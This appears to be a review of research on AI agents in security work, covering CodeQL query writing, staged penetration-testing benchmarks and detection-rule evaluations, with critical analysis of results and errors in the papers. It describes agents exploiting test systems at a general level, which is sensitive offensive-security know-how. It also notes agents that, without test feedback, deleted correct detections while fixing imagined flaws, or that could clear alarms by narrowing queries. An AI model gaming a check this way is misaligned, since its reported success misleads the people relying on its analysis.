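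Extra documentation sometimes lowered scores. On Linear, a project-management service, the relevant specification raised the average score by 1.7 points, but all four specifications together lowered it by 4.0. The same page could also help one model and hurt another. The calendar documentation raised Qwen3-VL's score by 12.3 points and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's by 11.9.

### Writing queries in CodeQL

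CodeQL, a real security tool, is closer to the unfamiliar API than to Java. It converts a code base into a database of functions, types and data flows, which an analyst searches with queries in CodeQL's own language. A typical security query specifies the sources where outside data enters the program, the sinks where that data could do damage, and the sanitizers, or checks that make the data safe. The query then returns every unsanitized path from a source to a sink.

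These queries are hard for language models to write, probably because few examples are public and the language keeps changing. A query can compile and still be useless. *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions* (Nazari, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to find places where a program compares two arrays with the wrong method. One draft query compiled but matched only integer arrays declared in one particular way, and it missed all three errors in the test program.

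In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent that writes a CodeQL query for a known CVE. The agent starts with the CVE description and the vulnerable and fixed versions of the project. A query succeeds if it compiles and reports a path through the faulty code in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one. The last condition is demanding because the query has to account for what the fix changed.

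The agent has up to ten rounds. In each, it can search a database of documentation and examples and use a language server for help with CodeQL's syntax. It then submits a query, and a validator compiles it, runs it on both versions and reports what went wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, QLCoder succeeded on 53.4% of 176 CVEs.

For the ablation, the team chose 20 CVEs and removed one component at a time. All five versions kept the validator's feedback.

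| Version | Successful queries | Queries that found the faulty code | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete QLCoder | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.67 |
| Without documentation and references | 4 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.32 |
| Without the language server | 5 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.32 |
| Without syntax trees of the project's code | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.41 |
| Claude Code with feedback only | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.33 |

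Removing the documentation led to six fewer successes, so here it clearly helped in a way that feedback alone didn't. Feedback alone was often enough to find the faulty code, as plain Claude Code did for 11 CVEs. But only two of its queries succeeded, mostly because the others still flagged the fixed version.

The sample is small, so each CVE accounts for five percentage points. The evidence that documentation helps is strongest if the four CVEs that succeeded without it were all among the ten that succeeded with it. In that case six results changed, all in the same direction, and the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The same calculation for the language server gives about 0.06. Those two rows differ by only one CVE, which is not a meaningful difference.

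The losses also overlap. Removing the three components one at a time reduces successes by six, five and five, which add up to 16, but removing all three together reduces them by only eight. A successful query apparently often needed more than one component, so documentation alone doesn't account for the six successes lost when it is removed.

The agent also lost more than documentation in the ablation. QLCoder's database contains the API documentation for the right version of CodeQL, along with sample queries, definitions of weaknesses and notes on vulnerabilities. The ablation doesn't separate the effect of the sample queries from that of the reference pages, and the Java study suggests that the examples may account for much of the benefit.

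Searching a larger collection of documents doesn't necessarily help with this task. Wang and colleagues also gave QLCoder open web search but removed it because the agent came to rely on it and filled its input with loosely related material.

### What a worked pattern adds

*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) comes closer to isolating the value of examples, with an experiment on false alarms. In one case, CodeQL warned that a name taken from a web request could reach a function that deletes files. The program had already compared the name with a list of registered datasets, so an outsider couldn't choose what to delete, but CodeQL's query didn't recognise the check.

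The researchers reviewed 500 false alarms by hand and wrote additions to the queries that recognise the common reasons for them. They then chose 50 other false alarms and asked two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, to change the query so that each alarm disappeared. In the unguided condition, the agent had the alarm, the project's code and the original query. In the guided condition, it also had the researchers' addition for the same query and reason, which it could adapt.

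| Agent | Condition | Queries that compiled | Queries that removed the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Unguided | 15 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Codex | Guided | 45 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Claude Code | Unguided | 18 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Claude Code | Guided | 46 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

The pattern doubled the success rate or slightly better. It's possible to see where the gain came from by splitting the rate into two factors:

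P(success) = P(compiles) × P(success | compiles)

For Codex, this is 0.30 × 0.93 = 0.28 without the pattern and 0.90 × 0.62 = 0.56 with it. The share of queries that compiled tripled, but the share of compiled queries that worked fell, as it did for Claude Code (from 0.78 to 0.67). The whole improvement therefore came from getting more queries to compile. The second share probably fell because the pattern let agents write valid syntax for harder cases, which they then didn't always solve. For example, neither agent wrote a query that compiled for alarms about file paths without the pattern. With it, nine out of ten compiled and three removed the alarm.

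A manual explains how CodeQL works, whereas the pattern contained correct code for a closely related problem. Because the researchers had matched the pattern to the reason for the alarm, it also revealed part of the diagnosis, and working out why an alarm is false is a good share of an analyst's work. The result therefore shouldn't be generalized to all documentation.

Sajadi and colleagues counted an agent's query as successful if it compiled and the target alarm disappeared. But an agent can remove a false alarm by making the query too narrow, and the query may then miss real vulnerabilities, which the success counts don't measure. Even the researchers' own careful refinements lost 7 of 56 correct reports.

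### What happens without execution feedback

*ARQ* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of letting an agent run its work. ARQ comes from a different group than QLCoder and improves existing CodeQL queries for C and C++ instead of writing new ones. Many vulnerabilities in these languages are memory errors, such as freeing the same memory twice.

ARQ first asks a model for two small, nearly identical programs on which the current query should behave differently. It runs both with a sanitizer, a compiler feature that detects memory errors as they happen (unrelated to the sanitizers in a CodeQL query). If the sanitizer reports an error and the query reports nothing, this proves that the query misses an error. The agent then edits the query, and ARQ accepts the edit only if the new version gives the right answer on this pair and all earlier ones.

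In the ablation, the agent could no longer run CodeQL on programs or use the sanitizer. It kept the CodeQL compiler and the language server, so it could still write valid queries. The team refined 12 official queries in each condition and counted correct detections on two collections of test programs, Juliet and FormAI.

| Queries | Juliet, with feedback | Juliet, without | FormAI, with feedback | FormAI, without |
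|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7,957 | 4,970 | 15,406 | 7,483 |
| Refined by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5,489 | 2,308 | 12,805 | 3,146 |
| Refined by GPT-5.4 | 4,946 | 546 | 12,457 | 849 |

The original queries made 5,110 correct detections on Juliet and 7,009 on FormAI. Compared with these baselines, the agents made the queries worse in five of the six cases without feedback, but only once with it. The agents' transcripts suggest that feedback helped because an agent that could not test a query sometimes imagined a flaw in it and removed correct detections while "fixing" the flaw. These losses did not show up in precision, which stayed above 98% throughout, because a query that reports less also raises fewer false alarms.

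The large drop for GPT-5.4 comes mostly from one of the 12 queries, which looks for memory that a program never releases. That query accounts for nearly nine tenths of the original detections, and GPT-5.4's edited version of it found nothing in either collection. This is still a serious failure, and a test on one ordinary memory leak would have exposed it. The FormAI figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without feedback is also doubtful, because the paper's counts for the individual queries add up to about 7,500, more than twice the total it reports. Overlap between queries explains small gaps elsewhere in the results but not one of this size.

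The ablation removed several things at once, including the sanitizer, the paired programs and the check against earlier pairs. Wang and colleagues say they measured ARQ's feedback as a whole and can't tell which part matters most.

### Documentation compared with feedback

The experiments so far compare different things, and a little notation makes this clearer. Let S(d, f) be the success rate on a task, where d is 1 if the agent has documentation and f is 1 if it can run its work and see the result. Documentation then has two effects that need not be equal:

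without feedback: S(1, 0) − S(0, 0)

with feedback: S(1, 1) − S(0, 1)

If the second difference is smaller, feedback partly replaces documentation. If it's larger, each makes the other more useful.

The Java study measured the first difference, since its models wrote one program without compiler feedback. Agent-Diff and QLCoder measured the second. ARQ measured the effect of feedback with syntax help present in both conditions. None of these studies tested all four combinations on the same tasks. The Java results look larger than Agent-Diff's 7 points, but the tasks, models and measures all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback provides most of the benefit of documentation.

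Agent-Diff offers a hint that error messages and documentation can reinforce each other. A language model labelled the errors in about 4,000 of its runs. Among runs that contained a wrong parameter, the pass rate was 21.3 percentage points higher when the agent had the relevant documentation. The agent can learn from an error message that a value is wrong, then find the correct value in the documentation. This isn't conclusive, because the errors that remained with documentation may also have been easier to recover from. Runs in which the agent chose the wrong API call altogether nearly always failed, with or without documentation.

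Two other studies removed feedback while leaving documentation in place. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), agents had to program in a language they didn't know. When they lost the tools for running and submitting code, their accuracy fell to 53.55%, hardly better than that of a simpler system that retrieved documentation repeatedly. Removing the tools for browsing the manual's structure lowered accuracy the least of any removal, although the agents could still search the manual in other ways. Feedback had a much smaller effect in SecGent, where repairs guided by test results raised the share of programs that were both secure and functional by up to 6.7%, mainly by restoring functions that the first draft had broken.

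The quality of the feedback probably explains some of this gap. A compiler error reveals a misspelled function but not a query that searches for the wrong thing. Nazari and colleagues gave their CodeQL system documentation, compiler messages and small test programs that the model wrote before starting the query. The test programs helped most. They showed that a query found nothing but not why, so the system also let the model write extra queries that printed intermediate values. In the array example, these printed the types of the values being compared.

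Many security flaws produce no error when the program runs. Encryption with a predictable key still works, and the Java programs in Lu and colleagues' study could have passed any number of ordinary tests. An agent gets useful feedback on such a flaw only if someone writes a test for it, which requires knowing that the flaw exists. SecGent also uses the retrieved weakness descriptions to write these tests. Before any code exists, its testing agent picks the description that best fits the task and writes a security test from it.

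## Testing each stage of a penetration test separately

A penetration test is a series of jobs, unlike writing a CodeQL query, which is one job with one output. When an agent fails to break in, the final result doesn't show which job it got wrong. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by dividing an attack into six stages and giving models the correct input for each. Their revised version, accepted in October 2026, changes the scoring of one stage and adds several checks on the results.

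### What passes between the stages

PentestEval covers attacks on websites from the outside. Slightly simplified, its stages are:

Information collection: I = collect(target)

Weakness gathering: G = gather(I)

Weakness filtering: F = filter(G, I)

Attack decision-making: wᵢ = decide(F, wᵢ₋₁, rᵢ₋₁)

Exploit generation: eᵢ = generate(wᵢ, tools)

Exploit revision: êᵢ = revise(eᵢ, rᵢ)

I is a profile of the target, with details such as its open ports, software versions and login pages. G is a list of weaknesses that might affect the target. F contains only the weaknesses from G whose conditions the target meets, so it excludes a Windows-only flaw if the server runs Linux.

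The last three stages repeat until the attack succeeds or no options remain. At step i, the model chooses a weakness wᵢ, considering the previous weakness it tried and the target's response to that attempt, rᵢ₋₁. It then writes an exploit eᵢ, and if the exploit fails, it uses the new response rᵢ to write a corrected version êᵢ.

Fixed tools, such as port scanners and web crawlers, do all the information collection, so every model gets the same profile. The benchmark scores models only on the other five stages. In the gathering stage, the model writes search queries and software runs them through a web search service, so the score for that stage depends partly on the search engine.

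The model receives official tool documentation in only two cases. When it writes a command for an existing security tool, it receives a set of tools with their documentation and picks one. When it repairs a failed command, it receives the documentation for the tool it used. It gets no documentation when it writes or repairs a Python script.

### Twelve scenarios and five experts

Two certified penetration testers built 12 vulnerable environments based on real incidents from the past decade. Each one supports a complete attack, usually in several steps. In one, the intruder logs in as administrator with a weak password, uploads a file and gains control of the server. Another contains a zero-day vulnerability, which here means one with no public documentation. The 12 environments provide 346 tasks and contain 291 weaknesses, of which 208 have a public CVE entry.

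Three more experts, who had more than three years in the industry or notable results in international hacking competitions, then attacked every scenario. They weren't allowed to communicate while they worked. All five experts reviewed and re-tested the solutions and merged the ones that overlapped. They settled disagreements by discussion and, where solutions conflicted, by majority vote. Building the benchmark took several months.

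Re-testing makes it unlikely that the reference answers contain attacks that fail, but they may still omit some that would succeed. Three people can miss a route, and voting for the most convincing solution may exclude another that works.

### Scoring lists, rankings and exploits

For gathering and filtering, the evaluators compare the model's list M with the experts' list E:

precision = |M ∩ E| / |M|

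recall = |M ∩ E| / |E|

Jaccard similarity = |M ∩ E| / |M ∪ E|

The numerator is always the number of weaknesses that appear on both lists. Jaccard similarity, the main score, divides this by the number of distinct weaknesses across the two lists, so it falls when the model misses a weakness or adds an irrelevant one.

Suppose the experts list five weaknesses: a default password, an unrestricted file upload, an outdated plugin, an exposed backup and a missing access check. One model returns the first three, plus three that don't apply. A second model returns only the first two.

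| Model's list | On both lists | On either list | Precision | Recall | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weaknesses, three correct | 3 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| Two weaknesses, both correct | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The second model has the higher Jaccard similarity even though it missed more. A penetration tester might well prefer the first list, because overlooking a way in is usually worse than checking three false leads.

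Decision-making is more difficult to score because several weaknesses may be reasonable next choices. Instead of naming a single weakness, the model and the experts give each candidate a priority from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (critical). The evaluators then compute Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( N(N² − 1) )

where N is the number of candidates and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate i. The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

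A model can score well on this measure even when its first choices differ from the experts'. Yang and colleagues found that 106 of 324 outputs had a correlation of at least 0.5 even though the model's top-priority set didn't fully match the experts'. The revised measure therefore multiplies the tie-adjusted correlation, ρ, by the Jaccard similarity of the two top-priority sets.

An example from the paper shows a drawback of this change. The experts gave three weaknesses the highest priority, while the model Qwen-Plus gave it to only one of those three. Its correlation was 0.976, but its final score was 0.976 × 1/3, or about 0.325. An agent only needs one weakness to try next, and the experts considered this one as good as any, so the low score doesn't mean the model made a bad choice.

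The main measure for exploit generation is functional correctness, the share of exploits that achieve their intended effect when run against the target. This is the most direct of the five scores because it doesn't require the model's answer to resemble anyone else's.

### Results for the five stages

The team tested nine models, the newest of which came out in August 2025.

| Stage | Measure | Average | Best model |
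|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness gathering | Jaccard similarity | 0.29 | Claude 3.7, 0.41 |
| Weakness filtering | Jaccard similarity | 0.55 | Claude 3.7, 0.78 |
| Attack decision-making | Priority score | 0.25 | Qwen-Max, 0.34 |
| Exploit generation | Share of exploits that worked | 0.26 | Qwen-Max, 0.44 |
| Exploit revision | Share of errors repaired | 0.60 | GPT-OSS-120b, 0.81 |

The scores in this table are more useful for comparing models within a stage than for ranking the stages by difficulty, because the stages are scored on different scales. A priority score of 0.25 isn't a 25% success rate, and it isn't comparable with a Jaccard similarity of 0.29. The overall average of 0.41 that Yang and colleagues give therefore has no clear meaning.

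The revision score also measures less than its name suggests, because a repair counted as successful if the exploit then ran without errors, whether or not the attack worked. The task used 36 exploits with syntax errors and gave each model up to five attempts to repair them.

The errors within each stage are probably more informative than the averages. In the gathering stage, the models found 45% of the weaknesses on average, but only 17% of those without a CVE entry, because information about these is scattered over blogs and forums. They also tended to look up the framework under an application and overlook the application itself. For example, one target ran a reporting system with publicly documented flaws, but most models searched only for flaws in its framework.

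About half of the filtering errors involved version numbers. Some models classified version 5.0.20 as outside the range 5.0.0 ≤ version ≤ 5.0.23, but answered correctly when the same range was written in words. Evaluators couldn't have found this problem from the result of a whole attack. A developer could fix it by rewriting the ranges in words before giving them to the model.

In the decision-making stage, the models judged each weakness by itself and ignored which ones had to come first. In the weak-password scenario, for example, GPT-4o didn't take into account that the attack on the server required a login. Telling the models the aim of each step raised their average score from 0.25 to 0.50, while only asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.31. The models could often choose a suitable weakness once they knew the aim of the next step, but they were poor at working out that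 aim themselves.

### Exploits and tool documentation

On average, 69% of the generated exploits had valid syntax, but only 26% worked. In nearly half of the failures, the model left out required parameters. For example, GPT-4o supplied only four of the 12 parameters that one exploit needed. In about a third of the failures, the model changed or removed unusual characters that the attack depended on, apparently treating them as errors.

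Commands worked 44% of the time, and Python scripts worked 20% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because commands are simpler. The documentation could also have helped, since only the command tasks included it, but the team didn't test those tasks without it. Even with the documentation in the prompt, commands failed mainly because of incorrect tool use.

The command figures are also unreliable. For Qwen-Max, the paper reports that only 1% of commands had valid syntax but 95% worked. That is impossible under the paper's definitions, because a command with a syntax error can't count as working. The Python figures don't have this problem, but the team limited Claude 3.7's replies to 1,024 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-R1 could use 32,768. Half of Claude's Python scripts had syntax errors, compared with a tenth of its much shorter commands, so the limit may have cut off many of the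 scripts.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of documentation in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, which shares several authors with PentestEval. They added missing tool documentation and usage instructions to PentestGPT. Its success rate with GPT-4o rose from 27% to 38% on XBOW, a set of 104 web security challenges. They expect this benefit to shrink as newer models learn more about security tools during training.

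### Putting the stages together

Yang and colleagues also ran complete attacks. Every AI system used GPT-4o and started with the correct target profile, so these tests didn't include reconnaissance. Each system attempted each scenario three times, making 36 runs. A run succeeded if it reached the last step of the experts' attack.

PentestGPT normally suggests actions for a person to carry out, and three security experts operated it in these tests. In an automated version, an agent replaced the experts. PentestAgent and VulnBot are autonomous multi-agent systems. The team also built a simple pipeline that passes each stage's output directly to the next, with no planner to coordinate the stages.

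| System | Success rate | Successful runs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT with a human operator | 39% | 14 |
| PentestGPT, automated | 31% | 11 |
| Simple sequential pipeline | 31% | 11 |
| VulnBot | 6% | 2 |
| PentestAgent | 3% | 1 |

The simple pipeline did as well as automated PentestGPT and far better than the two multi-agent systems. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its fixed order, which forces the model to complete every stage. In one scenario, an address needed for the attack appeared only in the source code of a web page. The pipeline found it during the information-gathering stage, PentestGPT found it after a long detour, and PentestAgent never found it.

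That explanation is plausible, but the systems also had very different limits. VulnBot's three roles were allowed five interactions each, and PentestAgent was allowed 100 commands for exploitation. The pipeline could try every weakness it had selected and revise each exploit up to five times, while PentestGPT had no fixed limit. Nuclei, a conventional scanner included as a non-AI baseline, could run for at most 600 seconds. A system with a tighter limit might have failed because it ran out of attempts.

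The systems rank differently on other benchmarks. On XBOW, also with GPT-4o, Deng and colleagues measured 27% for PentestGPT, 34% for PentestAgent and 39% for VulnBot. On 13 complete machines, PentestGPT took full control of five, and PentestAgent and VulnBot took full control of six each. These results count the best of three attempts, whereas PentestEval averages across attempts, and most XBOW challenges need only one to three steps. Still, VulnBot's 6% on PentestEval is weak evidence that autonomous multi-agent systems fail in general.

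### Replacing one stage at a time

The team used ground-truth injection to see how much each stage affects the whole attack. They replaced the pipeline's early outputs with the experts' answers, one stage after another.

| Correct answers supplied for | Success rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No stage | 31% | |
| Gathering | 50% | 19 points |
| Gathering and filtering | 53% | 3 points |
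| Gathering, filtering and decision-making | 67% | 14 points |

Providing the correct list of weaknesses produced the largest single-step gain. Yang and colleagues instead attribute the largest improvement to decision-making, but the last row, which has the highest success rate, also includes the benefit of the first two stages. Each gain also depends on the order in which the stages were replaced, so it can't be treated as a stage's fixed contribution.

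The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. With correct gathering, it reports five scenarios solved in all three runs and five solved in one or two, which is at least 20 successful runs out of 36, or 56%, rather than 50%. By the same calculation, the other two rates should be at least 58% and 72%. All three rates are well above 31%, so the main result still holds that better early stages led to more successful attacks.

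Exploit generation needs only the chosen weakness and the tools, so when experts make the decisions, as in the last row, the result depends only on generation and revision. GPT-4o succeeded in 67% of those attacks, although only 27% of its exploits worked in the separate generation test. The pipeline could revise a failed exploit, whereas the generation test scored only the first version. A low stage score can therefore understate what an agent achieves when it can retry, which is one reason multiplying the stage scores doesn't predict the result of a whole attack.

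### Failures between the stages

Supplying the correct inputs for each stage makes errors easier to locate but removes some of the difficulty. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, objects that the prepared starting points are idealised and that isolating the stages removes the information that would pass between them in a real attack.

A test that supplies a password at the start of a stage can't detect whether the agent would have forgotten it. Deng and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. They examined 200 failed runs by five systems and judged that in 58% of them, the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but failed for other reasons, such as forgetting a password it had found earlier or committing too soon to one route. Better tools resolved 68% of the failures on XBOW's short challenges, but only 21% on a simulated company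 network of five machines, where an attack takes five to ten steps.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of test, using 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. In the patch-only version, the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw, along with the crash report, and has to repair the code. In the end-to-end version, it has to find the flaw and create such an input first. Agents often succeeded at patching, but they had more difficulty finding and triggering flaws, which lowered their end-to-end results. Both versions use the same kind of vulnerability and the same checks on the patch, so comparing them shows more clearly how much the supplied input helped.

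### Other ways to be right

CyberGym-E2E also accepts patches that don't resemble the original fix. It runs the patched program to check that the flaw is gone and that the developers' own tests still pass. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) proposes a similar approach for penetration testing. It describes PentestEval's stage scores as valuable for diagnosing where agents fail, but its own method scores the reported vulnerabilities that evaluators can validate. Experts can add newly found vulnerabilities to the reference list.

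Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have missed some attacks. They argue that the priority levels allow for several good choices and that none of the models produced a strategy the experts hadn't already recorded. This is reasonable evidence about the models they tested but little evidence about stronger ones.

Newer agents do vary their routes. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested a later, autonomous version of PentestGPT with Claude Opus 4.8. On one practice machine, all six runs gained access through the same flaw but took different routes to full control. The evaluators' checklist accepted valid alternatives if the logs showed direct evidence of each step. Scoring each step against a single expert route would have marked some of these successful runs as partly wrong.

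### Wording, memory and newer models

The revised version of PentestEval also checks for other possible weaknesses in the design. Yang and colleagues reworded the prompts for three models and found an average change of 0.032 across 24 scores. Changing the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, hardly affected the overall average. Models refused only 6 of 648 requests to write or revise an exploit, and the team repeated those requests instead of counting them as failures. The low scores therefore don't seem to come from the particular wording of the prompts or safety training.

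Memorised information is harder to rule out. The team compared tasks involving vulnerabilities published before each model's training cutoff with all other tasks, and concluded that earlier publication gave no consistent advantage overall. But in gathering, all nine models had higher Jaccard similarity for the earlier vulnerabilities, by about 0.20 on average, while in exploit generation they all did worse on them. The comparison group includes weaknesses with no CVE entry, which are harder to find in a search, so the gathering result could come from memory, easier searches or both.

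A more serious limit is the age of the models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and replacing it with GPT-5 in the study by Deng and colleagues raised PentestGPT's XBOW score from 27% to 42%. Lovelace and colleagues' autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8 took over all three practice machines in every baseline run, although those machines have public solutions that the model may have seen in training, and the software around the model had also changed. Even so, the 31% to 39% in PentestEval is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

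Newer agents can still fail in ways that stage tests miss. Lovelace and colleagues also ran the autonomous version with Claude Opus 5 three times against a target that required a longer attack. Each time, the agent used all 60 of its allowed decisions without gaining access. Nearly all of its 56 to 59 tasks per run were for mapping the target or testing for weaknesses, and the final records of two runs contained no attempt at exploitation. The agent kept dividing the investigation into smaller pieces instead of acting on what it had found, even though it still had its earlier findings and never repeated a task with the same objective. PentestEval's separate stage tests can't reveal this problem because the evaluators decide when one stage ends and the next begins.

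## Checkpoints and hints in longer tasks

Evaluators have two ways to learn more than whether an agent succeeded while still letting it decide when to move on to the next step. They can score checkpoints during the run, or repeat the task, giving the agent different amounts of information, and compare the scores.

### From a threat report to a detection rule

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints to measure how well agents write detection rules. The Microsoft team took attacks from 37 public threat reports and detection references, carried them out on isolated systems and collected the logs. The agent can search 12 log sources, which cover one to three days and mix traces of the attacks with ordinary activity. It can also look up the reports, a library of existing rules and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

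Each task is a short request to detect a particular behaviour. The agent normally looks for a report about that behaviour and matches it to a technique in the catalogue. It then picks the relevant log tables and writes and refines queries. It has 70 messages in which to submit a working query for Microsoft's log systems and an equivalent rule in Sigma, a general format for detection rules.

| Checkpoint | What earns credit | Weight |
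|---|---|---|
| Threat report (r₀) | Finding a relevant report and explaining why it matters | 0.125 |
| Techniques (r₁) | Jaccard similarity to the reference list of techniques | 0.075 |
| Data sources (r₂) | Jaccard similarity to the reference list of log tables | 0.10 |
| Queries (r₃) | Running at least two successful queries | 0.05 |
| Detection rule (r₄) | F1 of the query's results, plus a grade for the Sigma rule | 0.65 |

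Each checkpoint has a score from 0 to 1, and the total is the weighted sum:

R = 0.125r₀ + 0.075r₁ + 0.10r₂ + 0.05r₃ + 0.65r₄

GPT-5-Mini, one of the tested models, grades the choice of report and the Sigma rule. Software grades the query by checking each row it returns against reference patterns and calculating an F1 score.

The test is still easier than a detection engineer's job, because the request already names the behaviour to detect. The final query also runs on the same logs the agent searched while writing it, so a rule that fits those logs too closely could get a high F1. Part of the Sigma rule's grade depends on whether the rule would work in production.

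### Credit for a rule that fails

An agent that earns full marks at the first four checkpoints scores 0.35 even if its rule detects nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close to this in one run, where it was asked to detect intruders who use a Linux scheduling command to run a program later. It found a report on exactly this technique, identified the technique and the right log table, and refined its query several times. It received 90% of the credit for the report and full marks at the next three checkpoints, but its query had an F1 of only 0.35.

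The F1 was probably low because the agent searched too broadly. The request concerned one way of passing work to the scheduler, but the final query also matched two others. A row counts as correct only if it fits every reference pattern. Some analysts might have welcomed the additional matches, so the low F1 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent misunderstood the attack. The rule still failed the test, and more than half of the agent's credit came from earlier steps. The paper gives the run a total of 0.552, but the listed parts add up to 0.602. The difference of 0.05 equals the credit for running queries.

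Chakraborty and colleagues tested ten models in 16 configurations, some of which differ only in reasoning effort. The table shows results for eight of the 16 on all 50 tasks.

| Configuration | Total | Earlier checkpoints (maximum 0.35) | Rule (maximum 0.65) | Tasks with two successful queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 0.637 | 0.266 | 0.372 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.287 | 0.337 | 92% |
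| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.278 | 0.310 | 88% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 0.572 | 0.235 | 0.337 | 38% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 0.572 | 0.226 | 0.346 | 72% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.541 | 0.204 | 0.337 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.419 | 0.193 | 0.225 | 2% |
| o4-mini | 0.360 | 0.167 | 0.193 | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and the two GPT-5 configurations earned the same credit for their rules, but they came second, fourth and eighth overall because their scores on the earlier checkpoints differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was third overall but eighth on rules alone. A company that wants good detection rules would do better to look at the fourth column than at the total. Small gaps mean little even in that column, since the standard error of the leading totals is about 0.035.

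The query checkpoint shows how an intermediate score can measure a habit instead of a skill. GPT-5 at low effort ran two successful queries on only 22% of tasks, compared with 92% for Claude Opus 4.5, but its rules were just as good on average. An agent that gets its query right the first time scores zero at this checkpoint, though Chakraborty and colleagues treat low scores there as a sign that a model is poor at constructing queries.

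Results vary greatly by platform. The 16 configurations averaged 0.585 on the 25 Linux tasks, 0.517 on the 17 tasks with Kubernetes (software that manages groups of containers) and 0.282 on the eight tasks in Microsoft's Azure cloud. An agent could score above the Azure average without producing a working rule. But every Azure task is a complex attack that leaves traces in several logs, while many Linux tasks have a single step, so the gap reflects the length of the attacks as well as the platform.

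An evaluator can also record the steps and give no partial credit for them. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated in November 2026, divides each of 100 private web tasks into four steps. A task counts as solved only if the agent proves all four. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. This rule prevents a high score for unfinished work, but the solve count alone doesn't show whether an agent usually fails at the first step or the last.

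### Taking the reports away

CTI-REALM also includes an ablation on 25 of the tasks. Five models worked without the tools for finding and reading threat reports, but they could still search the technique catalogue and the existing rules.

| Model | Total with reports | Total without | Drop in total | Drop in rule score (r₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.613 | 0.536 | 0.077 | 0.01 |
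| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.612 | 0.462 | 0.150 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.545 | 0.412 | 0.134 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.533 | 0.456 | 0.078 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.482 | 0.364 | 0.117 | 0.04 |

Without the reports, an agent automatically gets zero at the first checkpoint, whatever the quality of its work, and this zero causes most of the drop in total scores. The results therefore don't support Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that the reports are essential for high-quality rules. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 at that checkpoint on the full set of tasks, so the zero lowered its total score by 0.91 × 0.125, or 0.114, about three quarters of its 0.150 drop. The loss in rule quality accounts for only 0.06 × 0.65, or 0.039. For all five models, the automatic zero explains roughly two thirds of the drop or more.

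The reports probably help a little, because no model wrote better rules without them. Their effect may have been small because the request already described what to detect. An agent that had to decide which behaviour to detect would presumably depend on them much more.

Written advice had a similar effect on a weaker model. The team gave GPT-5-Mini a human-written workflow, tips on the tools, and templates for rules. Its total score rose from 0.371 to 0.432, and its rule score from 0.29 to 0.35. Its score for identifying techniques doubled from 0.22 to 0.44, but it was no more likely to run two successful queries.

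### Hints about places and weaknesses

The second method keeps the task the same and changes what the agent knows at the start. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used it to vary a task from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting a specified one. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applied it to much larger targets: 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Each task has three levels of information.

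| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The addresses of the entry points |
| 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also the layout of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each vulnerability | Also specific weaknesses, such as CVE numbers |

Agents had up to 150 steps for an application and 500 for a network, with a two-hour limit. The score for applications is the share of listed vulnerabilities that the agent exploited. For networks, the agent leaves a marker file on each machine it takes over, so each machine serves as a checkpoint in the score. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three attempts.

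| Model | Web 0 | Web 1 | Web 2 | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 14.6 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
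| Average | 10.4 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 13.9 | 23.0 |

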